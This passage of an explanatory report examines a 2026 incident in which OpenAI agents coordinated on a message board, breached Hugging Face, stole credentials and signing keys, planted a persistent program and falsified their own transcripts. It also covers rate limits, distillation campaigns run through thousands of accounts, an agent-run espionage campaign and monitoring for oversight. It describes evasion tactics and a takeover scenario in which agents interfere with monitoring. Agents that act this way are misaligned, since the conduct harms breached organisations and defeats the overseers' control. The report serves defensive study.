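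A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a very large group. If 5% of agents would otherwise leave their sandboxes to attack other systems, the reduction would bring this down to 0.05%, which is still 10 agents out of 20,000. In July, one agent was enough to start the main board. But the same settings would probably also make each newcomer less willing to join. OpenAI does not say how many runs the comparison used, or whether it tested agents that could communicate.

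Neither account compares groups of different sizes. Nobody has rerun the test with 100 agents instead of tens of thousands, with only solvable tasks, or with the same agents and no shared server. Without such comparisons, we can't tell how many copies the attack needed or which cause mattered most.

### What the outside researchers could check

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could cover. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected some judgement calls, but they stand by their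 conclusions.

At first they had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. For their last visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. After receiving it, they discovered for the first time that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the full set.

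This is good coverage of the board, but nearly all the transcripts come from agents that used it, so the reviewers could not compare those agents with the many that never found it, or that perhaps found it and ignored it.

There was far too much text for three people, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read it. These instances made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading, and Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". In an example that Semafor highlighted, one instance failed to say clearly that an act was malicious. A second then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had the message board's approval.

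A reviewer that shares weights with some of the attackers may also share their blind spots. This matters most for claims about motives, which depend on interpreting an agent's reasoning. The basic facts of the break-in are much more certain, because both companies had their own records.

Outsiders also criticised OpenAI for what it left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the agents received. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the intended flaw, so OpenAI had not told them to win by any means, but the exact wording could still have affected their behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical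 transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did. Other companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing or noticing them, so the number of public cases is a poor guide to how often they happen.

### A warning shot or an outlier

OpenAI's summary calls the incident a "warning shot", while its technical report describes an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Both descriptions can be true, but some parts of the combination were not rare. Agents created message boards in May, in June and at least twice on 8 July. OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models involved had tended to do this since May. These cases are not independent, since they involved related models and similar systems at one company, but they make it hard to attribute the incident to a single unlucky run.

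A single incident is enough to show that such an attack can happen. The reviewers could also use the records to trace how one agent's method reached others, by following messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that used them. They didn't need a comparison group for that. But nobody can use this incident to estimate how likely the next thousand agents are to do the same, especially if they have solvable tasks and the usual safeguards.

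Cotra, giving her personal view, went much further than the joint review. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the simpler cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover, in which AI systems would seize power from people. In her scenario, a hidden group of agents keeps itself running inside an AI company, interferes with monitoring and draws in newer models until it controls the company's AI development. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step in this scenario within about six months.

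The incident supports parts of this scenario. Agents cooperated for days, recruited newcomers and worked on ways to falsify records. But most of them were trying to get a better test score, and there is no evidence that they planned to take over OpenAI. "More than halfway" is an intuition about severity, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones the agents completed.

Cotra's strongest argument is that a group of agents trying to deceive human investigators might leave far less evidence than the July agents did. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scoring program, and they wrote openly about their plans. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that these agents were trying to avoid human attention, but the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find those signs.

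## What service records show about rate limits and accounts

OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 incident ran inside the company, so they needed no customer accounts. Outsiders usually need an account to run many copies of a commercial model, and the model's owner can limit how much each account does. Reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and American security agencies show how these limits work against people who can open thousands of accounts.

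### Allowances, spending caps and lockouts

A rate limit often works as an allowance that refills. Suppose a service lets a customer save up to 60 requests and adds one more every second. The customer can send 60 at once but then only one a second, so the service accepts at most 120 in the first minute and rejects the rest. The limit also contains accidents, such as the flood of requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

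Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for customers, describes separate limits on requests, tokens read and tokens written. In the lowest standard tier, an organisation may send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute. The limit covers the whole organisation, and OpenAI also sets its limits by organisation and project, not by user. A customer who starts 10,000 instances therefore has to divide the same limits among them.

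Identical copies can read more tokens than the rate limit, because text the service has stored from earlier requests doesn't count toward it. If 80% of what the copies read is stored text, such as shared instructions, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute lets them read 10 million.

A spending cap limits total spending over a longer period. Anthropic's lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month. If each request cost one cent, an organisation sending 4,000 a minute would reach the cap in under 13 minutes, and would then have to wait until the next month or ask for a higher cap. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar monthly limit, which OpenAI sets separately from any budget the customer chooses.

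A lockout counts failed logins to an account rather than requests from a sender. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written by the US standards agency NIST for government services, requires a service to disable a password or other login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. One hundred different guesses at a random six-digit code have a 0.01% chance of success. NIST chose the limit to balance the risk of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring access for people who get locked out, including honest users whom an attacker locks out by failing on purpose.

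Lockouts work well for passwords because the service can detect each wrong guess. An AI company often can't tell that a request belongs to an attack, so it can't count failed attacks reliably. A rate limit avoids this problem by counting every request, but the attacker can continue as soon as the allowance refills.

### The price of another account

Suppose an attack works once in 10,000 attempts and a rate limit allows each account 100 attempts a day. One account then has about a 1% chance of success each day. Three hundred accounts can make 30,000 attempts a day, which gives them about a 95% chance of at least one success. A single account would need 300 days to reach the same chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent and targets are equally weak. Real success rates usually rise more slowly with more attempts.

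The limit therefore protects the target only if another account is hard to get. Let c be the cost of an attempt, a the price of an account, m the number of attempts it allows each day, and d the number of days before the company closes it. The attacker's expected cost is

cost per success = [c + a/(md)] / p

If an attempt costs 10 cents and p is 0.0001, this gives:

| Price of an account | Attempts a day | Days before closure | Expected cost per success |
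|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 | any | $1,000 |
| $5 | 100 | 10 | $1,050 |
| $5 | 100 | 1 | $1,500 |
| $5 | 10 | 1 | $6,000 |
| $200 | 100 | 1 | $21,000 |

A company can make attacks more expensive by tightening the limit, closing bad accounts sooner or making accounts harder to obtain. A tighter limit also slows every honest customer, while the other two measures mainly affect attackers if the company can recognise them.

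### Why strangers are hard to count

Forging many identities is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered networks that protect data by storing copies on many strangers' computers. If one attacker poses as several computers, the network may give all the copies to that attacker and lose its redundancy. Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

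An attacker with 50 times the computing power of a network's weakest honest member can pass as 50 members, even if the network tries to tell strangers apart by giving each a hard calculation with a deadline. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass as any number of members. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails, because if three endorsements are enough, an attacker with three false members already accepted can admit as many more as they like.

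An AI company is a central authority for its own accounts, so Douceur's result does not mean its efforts must fail. But it still has to work out whether two applicants are the same person, often from email addresses and payment cards that other companies issued. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for doing this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check. The company must also find and cancel stolen identities.

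### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest documented cases involve distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distill their own models, but a competitor can also use distillation to copy abilities without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded.

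Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes further campaigns, including one by Alibaba that produced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The published numbers allow a rough calculation of how busy each account was:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 in total |
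| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million in a day | about 850 a day |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 a day |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 a day |

At 4,000 requests a minute, an account could send 670 requests, the average in the first row, in ten seconds. Moonshot's accounts, which Anthropic says forwarded requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude, were on average no busier than an ordinary office worker's. A few accounts may have been much more active than these averages, but a rate limit low enough to stop the campaigns would have made the service useless to most customers.

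One company also sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the model's private reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, but the company reused the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

OpenAI reported a similar case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. The operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce reasoning that the company normally hides. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

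Google published its own account of distillation attacks earlier in the year, according to Anthropic. The NSA, CISA and FBI named Google's Gemini among the targets, along with Claude, GPT and Grok, in a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The three agencies say the companies behind the campaigns spread requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. A rate limit at one provider therefore applies to only part of a campaign's requests.

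The developers have a commercial interest in these accusations, and their totals depend on how they attributed the traffic. But their descriptions of the methods agree closely, and the methods are better established than the exact totals.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by agents

An attacker can break into a system with far fewer answers from a model than it takes to copy the model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

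The group's software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

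In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 such attacks at once. But Claude sometimes invented findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators also had to check its results.

At its busiest, the campaign made several requests a second. Anthropic considers this rate impossible for a human, but even ten requests a second would be only 600 a minute, well below the 4,000 that its lowest standard tier now allows for Opus 5.5. A rate limit that lets customers run agents normally will also let an intruder run them. Anthropic says that the group's sustained activity, rather than any one request, eventually exposed it.

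### What linked the accounts, and how quickly

Investigators linked the accounts in the February copying campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, timing and technical details of the requests. DeepSeek's accounts sent coordinated traffic in identical patterns. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Operators can change addresses and cards, but a common purpose is harder to hide because thousands of accounts used to get the same narrow kind of answer tend to send similar requests.

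Some networks make enforcement harder by including ordinary customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests for copying with unrelated work. Closing a network like that can also cut off people who only wanted cheap access.

The reports give less detail about how long detection took. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it found them, but it gives no start date for the campaign. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, though by the end it had counted more than 13 million exchanges. OpenAI saw the first activity in its case in early July and published its report at the end of September, so detection took at most about 12 weeks. At Alibaba's peak rate, each extra week of delay would have yielded about 20 million exchanges.

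### Closing networks and reducing what they yield

Anthropic tries to trace a network of accounts to one organisation so that it can act against the whole network, but this is difficult. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The ban would have disrupted Alibaba far more if it had also covered the second pool.

By November 2026 OpenAI was also banning entire networks, which brought the total to thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. At $5 each, 10,000 replacement accounts would cost the attackers $50,000, which an AI company could easily afford, so the number of bans doesn't show whether the attackers were losing.

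The amount that attackers still collect is a better measure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut this amount by around 90% to 99%. Cuts of that size would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. The higher figure is close to the total for all three companies in February.

Some defences work without counting accounts. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, someone who needs millions of samples would collect about 1/270 as many from the same number of requests. However, about 1,500 independent attempts would still give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is enough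 for someone who needs only one.

Attackers can also switch to less protected models. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged less protected.

### What the checks cost honest users

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when its systems detect possible reselling or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. The company has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters often exploited. Limiting identity checks to suspicious accounts spares most users from handing over documents, but some honest people will still be flagged.

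Even a small error rate affects many people on a large service. Suppose a company has 100 million honest accounts and wrongly closes one in 10,000 of them. If it also closes 20,000 fraudulent accounts, a third of the accounts it closes are honest.

In early November 2026, users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning, including some who said they had never shared or resold access. OpenAI had not commented at the time, so outsiders could not tell how many bans were mistakes. The company had also begun to limit how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, which can affect families and small offices as well as resellers. In an earlier case, OpenAI restored a security researcher's account and apologised after a ban of 11 days, which can be serious for someone with unfinished work in the account.

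Anthropic starts some new organisations on lower limits and restricts how fast any organisation's use can grow, so an honest company that launches a thousand instances at once may have requests refused even when it is below its normal limit. It can avoid this by increasing its use gradually or by sending work that can wait to Anthropic's batch service.

Linking accounts also requires a company to examine what its customers do. In September, Anthropic described a search through 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. The search found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It may have been justified, but it exposed the work of many researchers who had done nothing dangerous.

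### Verified access and agent identifiers

Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish their intent. In two cases Anthropic describes, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become medicines or weapons. Anthropic had built its biology filter to keep novices from making known weapons, so the filter let most of this work through. Anthropic eventually banned the researchers for evading its regional restrictions, not for their requests.

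Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only through programmes for trusted users. It wants to check the institution behind an account and keep records of how people use the model. This makes misuse riskier for a laboratory, because one that loses its place in such a programme can't regain access with a new email address. But the checks also exclude capable researchers without a recognised institution, and a recognised institution may have harmful aims.

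The same approach suits hacking, where a company testing its own network needs much the same help as an intruder. The spies in 2025 got that help just by saying they worked for security firms. A verified-access programme could check an applicant's employer and which networks they had permission to test before giving them the tools.

Restricting access seems to have kept copiers away from some models. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. This is weak evidence that verification itself works, because the copiers had other strong models to choose from.

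Service operators may also want to know which agent is acting for a customer. Anthropic investigated one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If each agent had its own identifier, an investigator could separate these customers' activities and stop one agent without closing the whole account.

A rate limit based on identifiers fails if anyone can freely create new identifiers. Some agents in the July incident signed their messages with cryptographic keys. A signature can show that two messages came from a holder of the same key, but one agent can hold any number of keys. Each identifier therefore has to be traceable to a person or company whose identity someone has checked. The service could then apply one limit to all of that owner's agents. To protect privacy, the issuer of the identifier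 could keep the owner's name secret from the websites the agent visits, unless an investigation required disclosing it.

### Where account limits don't reach

Running a model with public weights doesn't require an account, so copying abilities into one can put them beyond the reach of account limits. Anthropic found that training on a leading model's answers can help another model gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the other model.

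Stolen credentials are a different problem because they give the thief someone else's allowance and good record. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group stole companies' API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI service. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Anthropic's highest standard tier allows 13,000 requests a minute to Opus 5.5 and $200,000 of spending a month, so a large customer's key can be far more useful to an attacker than a new account. Customers can reduce the damage by setting a much lower limit for each project, so that a stolen key gives access only to that project's share.

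## What service records show about monitoring many instances

Account limits do little to restrain an agent that is already inside a system with a valid key, so companies also monitor what their agents do. Operators can copy monitors as cheaply as agents, but people still have to check the alarms, and at large scale their time is often the scarce resource.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make a million runs a day, and ten of those runs do something truly dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. In general,

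share of alarms that are true = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·f]

where b is the share of runs that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous runs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. When b is tiny, f matters much more than d. Perfect detection would add only one true alarm a day, while a tenfold cut in f would remove about 900 false ones.

If each alarm takes a person ten minutes, 1,009 alarms will occupy 21 people for an eight-hour day. The company could have a second monitor read only the flagged runs. If that monitor also catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about eight true and ten false alarms will remain. This holds only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and two instances of one model would probably raise many of the same false alarms.

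Dangerous runs can be this rare. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six, or about one in 23,500, involved unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The monitor in the example would have flagged five or six of those runs, along with about 141 harmless ones. An ordinary company's rate should be lower still, because most of its agents don't take hacking tests.

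False alarms can be rare too. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI had its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, or about seven a day, and none triggered the most severe one. People could read that many alerts in full, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The count doesn't show how many dangerous runs the monitor missed.

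### What one catch shows about the rest

Having many instances also helps the defender. If 100 instances misbehave and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If they act one after another, the first catch comes at about the twentieth instance on average.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but copies often misbehave in the same way. Suppose the monitor always recognises 5% of the possible methods of misbehaving and never recognises the others. If all 100 instances use the same method, the chance of catching any of them is 5%. Running the same monitor again won't help, but a different kind of check, such as a log of network connections, might.

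Counting alarms across copies also helps to separate true alarms from false ones. If 100 copies run with the same instructions and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, three or more false alarms will occur in fewer than one such group in 6,000, provided the false alarms are independent. If the copies share a dangerous fault that the monitor catches 5% of the time, three or more alarms will occur in 88% of groups. A monitor that is too weak to rely on for a single run can therefore be quite good at detecting a fault shared by a group. However, copies can also share a harmless habit that sets off the monitor, so somebody still has to check a few of the flagged runs.

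Misbehavior caught in one copy is evidence about every copy, but the evidence helps only if someone acts on it for all of them. OpenAI's staff traced an alert on 27 June to the agents' message board but let the hacking test continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

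Anthropic treated OpenAI's incident as evidence about its own agents. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and identified three incidents of its own on 24 July.

### Reading runs together

During the July attack, one agent listed and read four files in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The files, which other agents had put there, contained data taken from the company's servers. The agent that read them never connected to those servers, so its actions might have looked like an ordinary download to a monitor that checked only that agent.

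OpenAI has described a similar problem within single long runs, where each step can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. After such incidents, it paused internal use of a new model and rebuilt its monitoring to examine entire runs. But a monitor that reads whole runs can still miss a plan that several agents carry out together.

An operator can find plans spread across several runs by grouping the runs by what they have in common. Grouping by account brings together requests that look harmless separately. Anthropic (2026) also gives each actor it finds abusing AI a designator, so its investigators can follow one actor through many cases. Grouping by target helps when the accounts differ. Four of the six affected runs Anthropic found involved the same organisation. One unexpected connection to a company might be a mistake, but several from separate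 runs suggest a shared cause.

According to OpenAI, its internal alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from events on shared resources: network activity, an outage of the package server and unusual use of login systems. None came from reading what the agents wrote, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests, so the alerts don't show that infrastructure logs work better.

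Investigators at both companies also found the same storage account, where the agents had kept files with a third company. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among the files in that account. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those logins, and its investigators had found both the account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

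Grouping can also produce false alarms, because thousands of agents used that server for ordinary work. A folder that many unrelated runs write to would be a more useful signal. OpenAI is adding decoys, which no harmless run should have reason to touch. Decoys may catch only a few intruders, but they can keep the false alarm rate f very low. With many copies running, one catch may be enough.

### Runs that no monitor read

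An accurate monitor still can't catch problems in runs it doesn't check. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the July hacking tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That claim has two weaknesses. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so an earlier version might have done worse. A warning one day before the breach could also have come after agents took over a Modal customer's program on 9 July.

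OpenAI's new monitoring rules depend on a model's capability. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a monitor must read its reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning (training through rewards) that involve tools. For models in the Astra class, the rule also covers all other work with tools. The monitors examine actions too, because written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what a model is doing (Fortune, 2026). A capability threshold doesn't account for the number of copies, although many weaker agents together might be more dangerous than one strong agent.

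Researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) cites METR's rough estimate that monitoring covered between 75% and 94% of some internal agent traffic before the exercise. If a company has a million runs a day, 94% coverage would leave 60,000 runs unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

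Anthropic has had gaps as well. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the company's internal safeguards into two groups. The first consists of monitors that read records afterwards, including records from training and tests. The second is meant to stop harmful actions before they take effect, and includes sandboxes, reviews of code changes, classifiers that block actions, and protection for model weights. An agent may do all its damage before a monitor reads its records, so the second group matters most for irreversible actions.

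The same report disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes. Anthropic also ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, about 400,000 a day, while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

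An operator could find such a gap quickly by sending a harmless test message through every route once an hour and checking that it triggers the filter. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that check whether its controls work.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". METR's reviewers broadly agreed with the new rating, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because they trusted the safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), they judged that Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public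 evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but did neither.

If limited ability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve, even if monitoring stays the same.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real incident

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company now expects them to pause the activity, whereas the 27 June test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

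Agents can still do a lot in an hour. In July, agents posted logins for Hugging Face's own systems 26 minutes after they first made one of its servers return internal data. OpenAI is therefore building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. Eventually, it wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

Pausing many agents costs little compared with a serious breach. The Navier–Stokes agents cost roughly $650 each for 88 hours, or about $7.40 an hour, so pausing 10,000 of them for half an hour would delay about $37,000 of computing. If a breach would cost $10 million and a pause would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is true is above 0.37%.

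The monitor in the first example passes this test, since about 0.9% of its alarms are true. But it raises an alarm every 86 seconds, so pausing all the agents for half an hour after each one would keep them stopped permanently. The operator can stop individual flagged instances without a second check, but needs one before stopping the whole fleet.

### How long discovery took

The known incidents show long delays between an agent's action and the company's discovery of it:

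| Activity | Began | Company noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system | January 2026 | August | about seven months |
| The earliest of three other Claude incidents | April 2026 | 24 July | about three months |
| OpenAI's agents exchanged notes on the package server | 12 May | around 26 May | about two weeks |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | nine days |

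The two-week delay shows that early detection is not enough. The leaders who handled the server outage in July still didn't understand the message board's importance, and nobody disabled the test until 20 July.

The organisations that agents break into may not notice either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations affected in its first set of incidents, and neither had detected the activity. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports this criticism.

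Anthropic's first review also missed a batch of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Staff found the batch, which included the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts that followed. The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

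Finding four known incidents is only a modest test of such a search. If the four were a random sample of similar incidents, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. But Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search, so the evidence is weaker.

Later reviews found milder cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour:

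- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction on data that required an access code or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool.

Some cases involved websites of federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. It says the cases it found had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. They still matter for monitoring because many copies could repeat a minor misbehavior, such as submitting forms without permission, thousands of times.

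### The cost of reading old transcripts

Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, to study the July incident. That is just over $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. The total also covered experiments, repeated readings and analysis of the message board, so reading each transcript carefully once would have cost less.

At $300 each, reading the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would cost about $42 million, and reading all 481 million transcripts about $144 billion. Most transcripts are probably much shorter than those from July and would cost less to read, but companies still can't afford to study every run in such detail. Anthropic's first stage was valuable because it excluded 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any.

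A random sample takes less effort to review and works well for common faults. By the rule of three, 300 randomly chosen runs have a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of runs. But if only ten runs in a million are dangerous, even a sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

In *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, Cross (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A month of investigation at that daily rate would cost about $15 million.

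OpenAI's newest monitors check a model's internal activity at every token as it runs, which adds about 20% to the computing required, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. For a Navier–Stokes agent, the extra computing would cost roughly $130. This cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, but an early alarm can avoid much of the later search through old records.

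### Stopping one instance or all of them

The smallest response is to stop one session. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the monitor in OpenAI's system for long-running agents can pause a session, and the user then decides whether it continues. This is reasonable for someone with one agent, but a user with 100 agents, each pausing once an hour, would have to decide every 36 seconds on average and would probably start letting sessions continue without much thought.

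Stopping a run leaves its notes, files and messages behind. Cross reports that one OpenAI agent wrote what the company called "jailbreak-like instructions" in its own notes. Such notes could pass the behaviour on to a replacement, as a saved prompt injection can.

To pause a whole group, the operator must end current runs and prevent new ones. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the active hacking tests, changed the test to fail on launch, and removed it from the list of available tests. It is also building tools that can stop all runs of a given kind of work, agent or task. After its own incidents, Anthropic briefly paused its in-house cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, tests by outside partners, and some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

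Pausing agents doesn't stop programs they have left on other machines. In July, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. It could have kept checking after every agent at OpenAI had stopped, and only Hugging Face could safely remove it. Companies therefore need to warn affected organisations quickly, even before they understand the whole incident.

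The operator must also cancel the passwords and keys that agents have obtained. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but four days later agents obtained new access codes valid for a year. On 13 July they stole a signing key, the secret that a server uses to mark a login as genuine. With that key, an agent can create administrator logins as fast as staff delete old ones.

Agents running on another model gained this kind of access on 19 July, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. To end it, the operator has to replace the signing key itself and search shared storage for copies of other secrets, and outside companies have to cancel their own logins.

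The broadest response is to quarantine the weights so that nobody can start new instances of the model. OpenAI quarantined its research model and related versions by moving the weights to restricted storage and removing the available copies from their original locations. On 25 July, it also stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Staff found a version still running on 29 July, which shows that a company needs a complete list of its models to be sure it has stopped them all. Unlike deletion, quarantine lets investigators run the model again under controlled conditions to study what went wrong.

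Quarantine does not fix the training that produced the behaviour, so a new model trained with the same rewards could learn the same behaviour. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.
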